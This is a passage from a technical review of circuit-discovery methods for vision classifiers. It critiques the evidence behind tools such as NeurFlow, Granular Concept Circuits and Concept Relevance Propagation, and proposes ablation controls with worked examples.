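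The paper interprets the variation as redundancy and suggests thinking of a class as having a distribution of plausible circuits. Sampling noise must also contribute, because the circuits became steadily more alike as the samples grew from 8 to 128 images. Ablating two of a class's circuits separately and then together would show how much of the variation comes from routes that can replace each other.

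Some variation may reflect real differences between inputs. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in GPT-2 small, and the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Larger samples would not remove this difference, and averaging over both templates would hide it. By Makou and colleagues' standard, though, the lack of overlap doesn't establish that the computations differ. A researcher would also have to test each group's circuits on the other group's sentences.

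### Searching for a backup circuit

A more direct way to look for redundancy is to remove a circuit and search for another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies animacy, the distinction between living or intentional beings and things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as a storm. In each of four language models, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's shift in preference between such sentences.

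After removing the whole circuit, the researchers ran the same discovery method on what remained. The best new circuit in any model recovered only 0.04 percent of the shift. When they removed just the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit recovered 5.6 percent. They conclude there was no strong, compact backup. They note, however, that a backup could be spread over many connections or appear only with different data or a different measure.

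The search adds less evidence than it seems to, because removing the top 20 connections had already reduced the shift to between 1.4 and 5.6 percent of normal in the four models. The remaining network could barely do the task, so there was little for a new search to find.

A shared bottleneck could also hide redundancy. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward block was one of the most important in these circuits. If two later routes depend on it, removing it disables both, so a new search can't show that one could back up the other. A better test would keep the early connections, remove only the later part of the circuit and search again.

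Punzo and colleagues also searched for circuits with three different sets of sentences, and the resulting circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. This overlap is high, but every sentence followed the same template, and the researchers chose examples on which the model had a clear preference. Although the circuits were highly repeatable under those conditions, they were less reliable outside them. With different sentences and proper names as answers, GPT-2 small's circuit was right in 5 percent of cases, while the full model was right in 86 percent.

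### A proposal for ablation and overlap

The same idea could show which parts of a Granular Concept Circuit depend on a few probe images. The procedure below is only a proposal.

The researcher would delete each probe image with probability 0.6, rerank the remaining images and repeat the tracing, perhaps 1,000 times. Each root and connection would then have a vote share, the fraction of repetitions in which it was found. The repetitions need little extra computation, because the researcher can reuse the activations on the probe set and the stored ablation results. New ablations are needed only when the tracing reaches a new neuron.

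The number of top inputs, $k$, should shrink in proportion to the probe set. About 20,000 of the 50,000 images remain after deletion, so $k$ should fall from 50 to 20 to remain the top 0.1 percent. Keeping it at 50 would bring in images with weaker activations and change what the overlap measures.

In the earlier example of a dog on a lawn, the photograph ranked 210th for the fine-line neuron and 480th for the brown neuron, and a neuron counted as a root if the photograph ranked in its top 500. After deletion, the cut-off would be about 200. The photograph would rank close to 85th for the fine-line neuron, so that neuron would be a root in almost every run. For the brown neuron, the photograph's rank would average about 193 and vary by about 11, so the neuron would be a root in only about three-quarters of runs, which makes the circuit that starts from it a borderline case.

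Connections would differ in the same way. Suppose one shared image is enough to pass the overlap test. A connection then passes roughly whenever at least one of its shared images survives the deletion:

| Images shared in the original top 50 | Approximate share of runs that keep the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.95 |
| 20 | More than 0.99 |

A vote threshold of 0.95 would remove most connections that rest on only a few images, without a separate rule for minimum overlap. To avoid discarding redundant routes, the researcher should keep connections with vote shares between 0.5 and 0.95 as a separate group and test whether the circuit's effect on the output depends on them.

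The formal guarantee would be little use here. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, it covers only one edit to a probe set of 50,000 images. Covering 59 edits would require keeping only about 500 images per run, too few to find a neuron's top 0.1 percent. The vote shares are more useful as a description of how much each connection depends on particular images.

Randomly deleting images can't reveal a cue that is common throughout the probe set. To find one, the researcher would delete images by content, such as all those with leashes, and check whether the connection between the leash neuron and the dog-head neuron disappears. Resampling the probe set also doesn't test the ablation results, which come from a single photograph. Repeating the ablations on other photographs of the same kind of dog would show whether the dependence is specific to that photograph.

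For NeurFlow, each deletion should remove a whole photograph, because patches from the same photograph overlap. With about 42 photographs per class and $p = 0.6$, around 17 would remain in each run, and $k$ should again fall from 50 to 20. NeurFlow always selects 16 core neurons per target, so the last few selected may differ between runs when neurons have nearly equal scores. Vote shares would show how many of the 16 selections are stable.

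## Using circuits to find the cause of a wrong prediction

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, the circuits active on it are candidates for the cause. A researcher can switch each one off or strengthen it, and see whether the right answer gains. Kwon and colleagues propose this as a use for Granular Concept Circuits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Trace the circuits for the misclassified image.

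2. Set the neurons of one circuit to zero, record the true class's logit, and restore the neurons. Repeat for every circuit.

3. Do the same again, but double the activations instead.

4. Rank the circuits by how much each change raises the true class's logit.

5. Look at the top inputs of the neurons in the highest-ranked circuits to see which concepts they respond to.

If silencing a circuit raises the true class's logit, the circuit was lowering that logit. If doubling the circuit's activity raises the logit, the circuit supports the true class, but perhaps too weakly to outweigh the rest of the network.

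### The schipperke and the soccer ball

Kwon and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 labels "soccer ball". Of the circuits they silenced, the one that raised the "schipperke" logit most had top images that resemble soccer balls. Of the circuits they doubled, the one that raised it most had schipperke-related concepts, which the figure's caption describes as black objects. In the text, they report neither the logit values nor whether either change corrected the answer.

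This example uses one image, and the circuits come only from the last residual block. After that block, ResNet-50 averages each channel's grid and computes every logit as a weighted sum of the averages. A channel with average activation $\bar{a}_c$ and weight $w_c$ for "schipperke" therefore contributes $w_c\bar{a}_c$ to that logit. Setting the channel to zero subtracts $w_c\bar{a}_c$ from the logit, and doubling the channel adds $w_c\bar{a}_c$.

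If the neurons in the experiment were the block's output channels, the two changes are equal and opposite, so the second adds no evidence. A researcher could calculate both by multiplying weights and activations, without tracing a circuit. Circuits would be more useful in earlier layers, where they could show which shapes or textures activated the ball neurons.

The ball circuit is also only the start of an explanation, because any network that answers "soccer ball" must have active neurons that support that answer. A fuller explanation would identify what activated them. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) does this for a photograph of a tiger cat that a classifier labels "boxer". It traces one chain of concepts from the lower half of the photograph to "tiger cat" and another from the upper half to "boxer". A researcher could test this by covering the upper half, which should restore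 "tiger cat". The same test for the schipperke would cover the region that excites the ball circuit.

The dog circuit is less informative about the error, since doubling it would probably raise the "schipperke" logit on correctly classified photographs too. Comparing its activation across many schipperke photographs would show whether it was unusually weak on this one. The same comparison would help with the ball circuit. If the ball circuit is just as active on schipperke photographs that the network classifies correctly, it can't be what distinguishes this photograph from those.

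### Which logit to measure

Ranking circuits by the true class's logit can miss the cause, because the answer depends on how that logit compares with the others. Suppose the "schipperke" logit is 10 and the "soccer ball" logit is 12, and silencing three circuits has these effects:

| Silenced circuit | Change in "schipperke" | Change in "soccer ball" | "Schipperke" minus "soccer ball" afterwards |
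|---|---|---|---|
| Ball panels | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Black fur | −3.0 | +0.5 | −5.5 |

The ball-panel circuit has the largest effect on the logit of the true class, "schipperke", but the model still predicts "soccer ball" when that circuit is silenced. Silencing the grass circuit corrects the prediction by lowering the "soccer ball" logit, leaving the "schipperke" logit unchanged. Ranking circuits by their effect on the difference between the two logits therefore puts the grass circuit first.

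For a basketball photograph that a network labels "volleyball", *FaCT* (2025) splits the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits into contributions from the same set of concepts. A concept that adds equally to both logits can't explain why the network predicted "volleyball", however large its contribution.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a circuit's output as a logit for each candidate answer. This makes it possible to test whether the suspected circuits are sufficient to produce an error, by keeping only those circuits and checking whether the network still makes the same mistake.

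### False "bee" predictions

Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow to test whether flower petals bias ResNet-50 towards predicting "bee". Kim and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that they do, after generating captions for images and looking for common keywords. Captions can show that petals are common in those images, but not that the network relies on them.

In the last block of ResNet-50, NeurFlow's circuit for "bee" has groups of neurons for pink petals, green background and bees. To measure how strongly a photograph excites a group, the researchers cut it into crops and score each crop $v$:

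$$M(v) = \left(\prod_{s=1}^{n} \frac{|a_s(v)|}{\max a_s}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of neuron $s$, and the maximum is over the probe set. In practice, the score uses the five neurons closest to the group's centre. If all five are at 80 percent of their maximum, the score is 0.8. If one drops to 1 percent, the score falls to 0.33, and if one drops to zero, the score is zero. A polysemantic neuron that responds to something other than petals therefore can't produce a high score by itself.

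Most of the images misclassified as "bee" scored high for petals and green background. The captions had not revealed the green background. When Cao and colleagues masked the groups' neurons, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. They report consistent results in other layers and classes.

Masking each group lowered the "bee" logit most on images that showed that group's concept. But these images were image crops from the probe set and validation photographs of bees, so they don't directly show what the neurons responded to in the false positives.

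The masking is better evidence of a bias than the captions, but it doesn't fully establish one. NeurFlow selects neurons for their influence on the class, so masking them could make the network miss real bees too. If petals are a misleading shortcut, masking the petal group should correct many false positives, and the network should still recognise most real bees. Cao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

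Neuron groups can also share neurons, so masking the petal group may switch off part of the bee group. Masking only the neurons unique to the petal group would separate the two effects. Some of the false positives may not be mistakes, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and a photograph labeled "daisy" may show a bee on the flower.

### The comparison with NeuCEPT

Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT, a 2022 method by Vu and colleagues that searches for neurons critical to the output. They took the top 16 neurons from each method in ResNet-50's last block and sorted both sets into groups. They then masked the two groups that scored highest on a misclassified image.

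For "bee", masking the neurons found by either method changed the prediction. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", masking NeuCEPT's neurons had no effect on the probabilities, while masking NeurFlow's smaller set of neurons changed them substantially.

Three classes are too few to establish a general advantage. The experiment also compares only the methods' choice of neurons, not two complete diagnostic procedures, because both sets of neurons went through NeurFlow's grouping and scoring.

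A broader comparison covered ten random classes and all layers. The F1 score between the two methods' sets of neurons was 0.49 in ResNet-50 and 0.56 in GoogLeNet. Because the sets were the same size, this means they shared about half their neurons. Two methods can therefore identify rather different neurons as possible causes of the same mistake.

### Editing background concepts

*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ViSAE, a set of tools for explaining and correcting the predictions of vision transformers. ViSAE uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a layer's activations into a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. It matches each feature to a word, such as "tree". To trace a circuit, it sets one feature to zero, converts the list back into activations, runs the next block and records which features become less active.

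Li and colleagues also looked for patterns in 1,900 misclassified images from 38 classes by comparing the concepts active in right and wrong predictions. They list seven types of failure, including background shortcuts, colour bias and confusion between a part and the whole. The percentages they report for these types correspond to whole numbers of classes (23.7 percent is 9 of 38), so they seem to have assigned one type to each class, although images within a class may be misclassified for different reasons.

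The editing experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land and water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn to use the background. Accuracy is usually lowest for waterbirds on land.

In one example from that group, the model answered "landbird" with 54 percent confidence. The strongest concepts were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Setting "tree" and "rock" to zero changed the answer to "waterbird" with 89 percent confidence, while raising both to 5 increased confidence in "landbird" to 94 percent. These opposite effects are good evidence that the two concepts influence the answer. But "water" remained active, and it may also be a background cue. If so, the edit corrected the answer partly by removing background cues for "landbird" while leaving one for "waterbird".

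*Inside the Visual Mind* reports that editing improved accuracy over the whole group by 48.2 percent, 23.8 percent better than existing methods. Its abstract doesn't give the baseline accuracy, but a benchmark website lists the final accuracy of Li and colleagues' method as 98.5 percent. If the improvement is in percentage points, this implies a baseline of about 50 percent.

Chen and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on ViSAE, later reported a smaller gain with a different method. They traced one circuit on training images with water backgrounds and another on images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the bird and that features in only one represent the background, and replaced the latter with their means. The resulting accuracies were:

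| Edit to the model | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Same method with a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| SpLiCE, with land concepts chosen by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Features in only one of the two circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The random edit shifted predictions for both groups towards "landbird", which shows that an edit can change a group's accuracy just by favouring one answer. The circuit-based edit may have partly worked by favouring "waterbird", since it raised accuracy on waterbirds and slightly lowered it on landbirds. Testing the edit on landbirds on water would settle this, because their accuracy should rise if the edit removes background cues and fall if it merely favours "waterbird". Chen and colleagues report results only for the two groups on land.

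The comparison also leaves out ViSAE, although ViSAE's listed accuracy is far higher than the paper's 71 percent. Without a test under the same conditions, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the methods.

### Telling a diagnosis from a plausible story

A researcher who already knows that the network answered "soccer ball" can easily find a picture among the top inputs that seems to explain the answer. A prediction made before seeing the result is less likely to come true by chance. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that establishing a cause requires controlled edits that change the output in predictable ways. For the schipperke, the researcher might predict that silencing the grass circuit will correct the network's answers for other dogs on lawns that it calls soccer balls, but have little effect on its answers for dogs indoors.

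The prediction should also include a matched control, in which silencing the same number of equally active neurons should correct far fewer images. Chen and colleagues drew their random features from the highly active ones, so their control was closer to this than Cao and colleagues' was.

Testing on new images matters because a researcher who tries enough circuits on one photograph will probably find one whose removal corrects the prediction. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) guarded against this on the Waterbirds dataset by identifying background features on training images, using validation images to choose how many to remove, and measuring the result on a separate test set. It also included random ablations.

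Accuracy on the worst group rose only from 22.43 to 24.61 percent in the best layer, and applying the same procedure to the model's own neurons produced no gain in any layer. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4 percent in other groups, the best result was 36.6 percent. The low starting point makes these figures hard to compare with the other Waterbirds results, but they suggest that a feature can track the background without controlling the answer. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accordingly discards features that aren't both interpretable and steerable.

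A limit on losses in other groups covers only the groups in the dataset. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that Waterbirds tests a single shortcut, the background, and calls this a simplified setting. A wider check would apply the edit to the full validation set and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. For example, silencing the ball circuit might correct the schipperke prediction but make the network miss half of all soccer balls. The circuit could still have caused the original error, but removing it would be a poor fix.

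## One circuit per class or several per image

The ball circuit in the schipperke example belongs to one photograph. It could explain ResNet-50's mistake there and still be a poor guide to how the network usually recognises soccer balls. Circuit methods differ in scope, and each scope suits a different question:

- A circuit for a class answers what evidence the network typically uses for "soccer ball".
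- A circuit for a concept given by examples answers which neurons carry a property, such as printed text, whatever the class.
- A circuit for one image answers what the network used on that photograph.
- A circuit for one concept within an image answers what happens to one part of the photograph's content, such as the grass.

NeurFlow traces whole classes and Granular Concept Circuits traces single concepts within an image. Both built on work from the preceding three years.

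### Tracing one prediction backward

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, explained single predictions by dividing a class logit among the neurons that produced it. Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ for the class. If neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$, it receives

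$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

For example, suppose the dog-head neuron has relevance 4 for "dog", and its input is 6 from the fur neuron and 2 from the eye neuron. The fur neuron then receives relevance 3 and the eye neuron 1. Repeating this step carries the relevance back to the pixels.

Earlier methods did the same but mixed all concepts in one heatmap. Concept Relevance Propagation passes relevance only through the channels the researcher selects. If the researcher keeps the fur channel and blocks the others in its layer, the heatmap shows where fur counted as evidence for "dog". Adding up the shares of relevance between two channels over all positions gives an edge in a graph of channels. In VGG-16, one such graph connects a channel for animals on branches to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

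Kwon and colleagues list the method as producing no circuit, and object that relevance between pairs of adjacent layers is too limited to capture how a circuit works. However, the method's published graph links such pairs across three layers, and Granular Concept Circuits also scores one pair of layers at a time. The larger difference between the two methods is that relevance depends on the class being explained.

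Two neurons can respond to many of the same images but support different answers, and their roles can change from one image to another. Comparing only their top inputs can miss these differences. Achtibat and colleagues examined four VGG-16 channels that all activate on buttons and keys. On a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the correct class, and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. On a laptop, these roles were almost reversed.

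The researchers also chose each channel's example images by relevance instead of activation. For the classes "safe", "whistle" and "can opener", one channel's images showed a faint watermark, a spurious cue that many ImageNet photographs contain. The same channel's images showed whiskers for "puma" and the web for "spiderweb". Removing the channel to eliminate the watermark cue could therefore harm classes that use the channel legitimately.

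### One graph for a class

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, extended concept graphs to whole classes. Their nodes are directions that can involve every channel in a layer, since one channel may carry several concepts. The method starts from 50 photographs of the class and has three steps:

1. Divide each photograph into regions with similar activations, starting at the highest layer. Each region is then divided further using the activations of the layer below.

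2. Cut out the regions, run each through the network separately, and cluster the results within each layer. The centre of each cluster is a concept.

3. For each pair of concepts in different layers, test whether strengthening the lower one moves the network towards the higher one.

For the third step, the researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish the lower concept's regions from random images. The direction $v$ that separates them represents the concept. If $z$ is the lower layer's activation on a region that shows the higher concept, $g$ the computation between the layers and $q$ the higher concept's centre, the sensitivity is

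$$S = -v \cdot \nabla_z \lVert g(z) - q \rVert$$

A positive value means that a small step along $v$ brings the higher layer closer to $q$. The published formula omits the minus sign needed to match the researchers' description, so a positive value there means the opposite. The edge weight is the fraction of regions with a positive value. If strengthening "wheel" moves 40 of 50 regions closer to "wheel on the road", the weight is 0.8. Like the Neuron Sensitivity Score, this weight doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny but consistent influence gets a weight of 1.

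Kowal and colleagues suppressed one random concept in each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, which is good evidence that the network uses the concepts. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to the class had higher total logits. This is weaker evidence for the edges, because they summed the logits over each concept's regions, so a concept with more regions could have a higher total.

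The number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the networks and fell to about two near the output, usually the object and its background. The method may be partly responsible for this drop, because the average region in the last layer analysed in ResNet-50 covered 48 percent of the image, leaving room for only about two regions per photograph. The two final concepts are therefore weak evidence that the network represents a class in only two parts.

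A four-layer graph took 15 minutes to compute and one covering every layer took 36 hours. The researchers used these graphs to study a tricycle that ResNet-50 labelled "rickshaw". The wheel and handlebars were closest to concepts in the tricycle graph, while the folding hood and background were closest to concepts in the rickshaw graph. This suggests that the hood helped cause the error, but the researchers didn't suppress the hood concept to see whether the label changed.

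In Kwon and colleagues' user study, 70 percent of participants judged Granular Concept Circuits more meaningful and diverse than the Connectome. If each of the 33 participants gave one answer, 70 percent is 23 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 83 percent. The criterion also favours a method that produces several circuits per image over one that summarises a class in a single graph.

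Preference is also a poor measure of usefulness. Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a classifier relied on a black border around the image, with 25 people assigned to each explanation method. With Concept Relevance Propagation, participants recognised 89.1 percent of cases in which the border mattered and 72.6 percent of those in which it didn't. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Yet participants rated Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear of the five methods. A similar task would compare Granular Concept Circuits and the Connectome better than asking people which they prefer.

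### One circuit from a few examples

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, used example images to specify a concept. For each image $x$, they multiply the size of a source channel's activation by the gradient of the target's overall activation:

$$A_{mn} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} |a_m(x)|\, \frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

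Here $X$ is the set of examples, and $\lVert a_n(x)\rVert$ is the length of the target's grid when treated as a vector. A source scores highly if it is active on the examples and the target is sensitive to it. The algorithm then builds a circuit with a fixed number of neurons, $k$, in each layer:

1. In the first layer, keep the $k$ neurons with the highest total scores over all neurons in the next layer.

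2. In each later layer, keep the $k$ neurons with the highest total scores from the neurons already chosen in the layer before.

3. Go back through the layers, choosing again by the connections to the selected neurons in the layer above. Then go forward, choosing by the connections from those in the layer below.

4. Repeat the backward and forward passes until the selection stops changing.

With $k = 5$ and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the method found all four neurons of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1. It also found other car neurons. Using a fixed $k$ is a limitation because a concept may need two neurons in one layer and twenty in another.

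The researchers tested the method on a network whose concepts they could control. They built a dataset, CatFish, in which each image combines photographs from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and the correct answer is the pair. They trained InceptionV1 on 20 such pairs, then used 25 images to trace a circuit for each of the ten single concepts. Finally, they blocked the connections between each circuit's first two layers.

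Blocking a concept's circuit lowered accuracy on pairs that contained the concept but not on other pairs. When the researchers blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every pair containing a loafer. Blocking the most active neurons, a stricter control than the random neurons Kwon and colleagues used, did less damage. The result is strong evidence that the circuits carried specific concepts. However, CatFish is much simpler than ordinary photographs, and the researchers trained the network to combine exactly these concepts.

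The method can also isolate a concept that spans several classes. CLIP can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if the image also contains the words "green traffic light". Rajaram and colleagues used a small set of images to find a circuit for text. Removing this circuit, 6 percent of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy on images with misleading text from 3 to 87 percent. The researchers tried several layers and circuit sizes, so the figure may be somewhat inflated if they chose the best setting on the test images.

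### Why were Rajaram's curves steeper?

Rajaram's method produced slightly steeper curves than Granular Concept Circuits in the edge tests on ResNet-50's last block, so its highest-ranked connections mattered more. Kwon and colleagues respond that Granular Concept Circuits finds separate circuits for individual concepts, while Rajaram's method finds a single circuit tied to class labels. They argue that their circuits extract richer information and so cause a larger drop in performance.

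The published method isn't tied to class labels. The attribution formula contains no logit, and the examples can come from several classes, as in the car circuit. If the researcher chooses examples that all belong to one class, those examples can indirectly tie the circuit to that class. Rajaram and colleagues compared the circuits for "tabby–pyjamas" and "tabby–joystick" and found five shared neurons that responded to tabbies. So a method that returns one circuit per set of examples can still find concepts common to several classes.

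The explanation also does not separate the steepness of the curves from their total drop. Steepness depends on whether the most important connections are removed first, while the total drop depends on everything removed. Several merged circuits may contain more connections than one circuit, so removing them all could do more damage even if each connection carried less information. A fair comparison would remove the same number of connections from both.

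A simpler explanation for the steepness is the division in the Neuron Sensitivity Score, which can rank a faint connection above a strong one:

| Connection | Fall in target's activation | Neuron Sensitivity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fur to dog head | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Fur to cat head | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Blue to boat | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Ranking by score removes the blue–boat connection first, although that connection barely matters. Rajaram's scores keep the size of the effect, so ranking by them would probably remove the fur–dog-head connection first. This would make Rajaram's curve steeper even if both methods found equally specific concepts.

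Kwon and colleagues could test this by ranking their connections by the fall without dividing it. If the difference disappeared, the division would be the cause. Otherwise, they could run Rajaram's method on the single query image to remove any effect of averaging over examples. Any remaining difference would then reflect other factors, such as the use of gradients instead of ablation. The published comparison changes all of these at once, so it can't show that granularity explains the result.

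### Several circuits through one neuron

The methods above treat a channel as one node, or replace it with a direction across many channels. PURE, by Dreyer and colleagues, splits a channel into several "virtual neurons", each with its own circuit. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, the method multiplies activation by gradient to estimate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. It then groups the 100 lists of contributions into a fixed number of clusters. To explain a new image, the researcher computes its contributions and assigns it to the nearest cluster.

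PURE separated long-haired dogs from mazes in one ResNet neuron. Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting greatly improved visual coherence for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, but most neurons benefited less. Some neurons appeared to have three meanings, so two clusters were too few for them.

Visual coherence can be the wrong standard, though. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP, which the researchers used to judge similarity, separated the dogs from the windmills, while PURE grouped the images differently. If the neuron detects triangles, splitting its images by object would make each group look more uniform but explain the neuron less accurately.

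PURE leaves the network unchanged, so researchers can't switch off or visualise its virtual neurons like real ones. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) solved this by building the split into the network, although according to Bağcı and colleagues it requires labelled concepts. Their method, DUNE, needs no labels and determines the number of subunits from the data. Its subunits had an average similarity of 91.66 percent across repeated runs on the same images, compared with 86.85 percent for a sparse autoencoder designed for stability.

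Real subunits also allow tests that PURE can't support. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that most influenced a captioning model's answer to "Is there a cake in the image?". This could remove the cake from the captions while keeping more of the other objects than suppressing whole neurons did. But DUNE splits each neuron separately, so several neurons can produce subunits for the same concept, and a circuit drawn from these subunits could contain many duplicates.

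### Class and image circuits from the same features

More recent work on vision transformers replaces neurons with learned features. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one feed-forward layer and helps reconstruct the output of that layer and later ones. Chen and colleagues, whose single-image circuits come from the same kind of model, also drew global circuits. These use the learned weights, multiplied by how often two features are active together:

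$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0,\ a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

A weight of 2 between features that are active together 1 percent of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features active together 40 percent of the time becomes 0.2. How often two features are active together depends on which images the researcher uses to count, so only $w$ is independent of the input, although Chen and colleagues describe the global circuit that way.

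To test the global circuits, they replaced the ten features with the strongest connections for each class with their means, over 50 ImageNet classes:

| Network | Intact | Top ten by adjusted weight removed | Top ten by raw weight removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

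The adjusted weights found more important features in all three networks, but the effect was much smaller in DINO. This result supports using the circuits to summarize a class, although it tests only their features and not their edges.

Chen and colleagues also used the global circuits to look for spurious cues, which they define as features with a high weight but few joint activations with the class. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", matching earlier work. But they had introduced the adjustment because features rarely active together can have large weights by accident. Their search looks for the same combination and could produce false alarms, so a researcher should ablate each suspected feature before calling it a shortcut.

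They also combined the image circuits over all images of a class before measuring how much of the output the combined circuit preserved. On CLIP, these circuits scored 24.4 percent higher than ones made with sparse autoencoders, but this doesn't show that the circuit for any particular photograph is accurate.

### Separating a concept from its cues

A circuit of any scope may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) addressed this problem in a small transformer trained on Python code. Neurons that are always active on `break` statements might be responding to the command to leave a loop, or just to the word "break".

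Wilam generated 63,800 short programs that combine 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, with 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `list`. For each kind of syntax, the circuit is the set of neurons that stay active whichever object appears with it. The circuit doesn't include connections, and each neuron is an entry in the feed-forward output. According to the paper, the programs cover all 1,276 combinations, but 43 times 63 is 2,709, so the coverage appears to be incomplete.

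The control programs contain the word but not the command, such as `x = 42 # break`, where "break" is only a comment. Wilam applied the same activity threshold to these programs and compared the resulting set of neurons with the original circuit. Neurons only in the original circuit are "concept-only", and those in both are "shared".

With the strictest threshold, concept-only neurons made up 62.5 percent of the circuits for six simple statements in one layer (10 of 16 neurons), 58.2 percent for 18 more complex kinds of syntax (32 of 55), and none for built-in objects. These percentages come from very few neurons. Averaged over layers, the concept-only share for syntax ranged from 1.6 to 9.9 percent depending on the thresholds, compared with 0.3 to 2.4 percent for built-in objects. Syntax consistently had the larger share, but most neurons in its circuits also responded to the word alone.

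Image methods could copy this control. To test the dog circuit, a researcher could trace circuits in the same way for photographs of fur coats, empty lawns and leashes without dogs, then compare the results. Neurons found only with dogs might represent the concept itself. Shared neurons could still belong in the dog circuit, since a dog detector may legitimately use fur. But if every neuron in the dog circuit also appeared in the circuits for lawns, the label "dog" would be wrong.

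The control is harder with images, because software can check whether a program contains a `break` statement but can't check whether a photograph of a lawn has everything a dog photograph would have except the dog. Wilam also didn't ablate any neurons, so the concept-only neurons may have no effect on the model's predictions. An image study should ablate the dog-only neurons and the shared neurons separately, and measure the effect of each ablation on photographs with and without dogs.

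### What averaging over a class does

The methods differ in how much they combine before a researcher sees the result:

| Work | Input | Output | Unit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | One image and a class | Heatmaps and a graph | Channel | People detected a planted cue more accurately |
| Kowal and colleagues | 50 images of a class | One graph | Direction across channels | Suppressing concepts reduced accuracy |
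| Rajaram and colleagues | 25 to 100 examples in the main tests | One circuit | Channel | Blocking a circuit removed its concept |
| Dreyer and colleagues | A neuron's top 100 images | One circuit per meaning | Part of a channel | Groups of images became more coherent |
| Cao and colleagues | Images assigned to a class | One circuit with grouped neurons | Channel | Removing core neurons reduced accuracy |
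| Kwon and colleagues | One or more images | One or more circuits | Channel or hidden entry | Removing circuits lowered logits or accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | One image, or a class | One graph at either scope | Learned feature | Removing features reduced accuracy |
| Wilam | Programs with and without a concept | Sets of neurons without edges | Feed-forward output | Activation patterns only |

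Suppose a researcher measures how much three source neurons raise the dog-head neuron's activation in 50 portraits and 50 full-body photographs:

| Source | Portraits | Full-body photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leg | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The average gives snout and fur the same importance, although the network uses the snout only in portraits. It also removes the leg neuron from the circuit, although that neuron matters in every photograph. So a circuit for the class could describe a mixture that the network never uses on any single image.

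Clustering can preserve some of these differences. For the class "jay", the Connectome had separate final concepts for blue jays and other jays, and NeurFlow draws separate edges to different groups of a neuron's top patches. But the groups don't separate variation that the clustering fails to detect.

On the other hand, averaging reduces the influence of chance features of individual photographs. If a neuron's effect varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100 independent images has a standard error of only 0.2. A class circuit is therefore better for finding a bias that affects many images, such as the petals in false "bee" predictions, but worse for finding a rare cause. A watermark that adds 4 to the neuron's effect in five of 100 photographs raises the average by just 0.2, the same as the standard error, even if it determines the prediction in all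 five.

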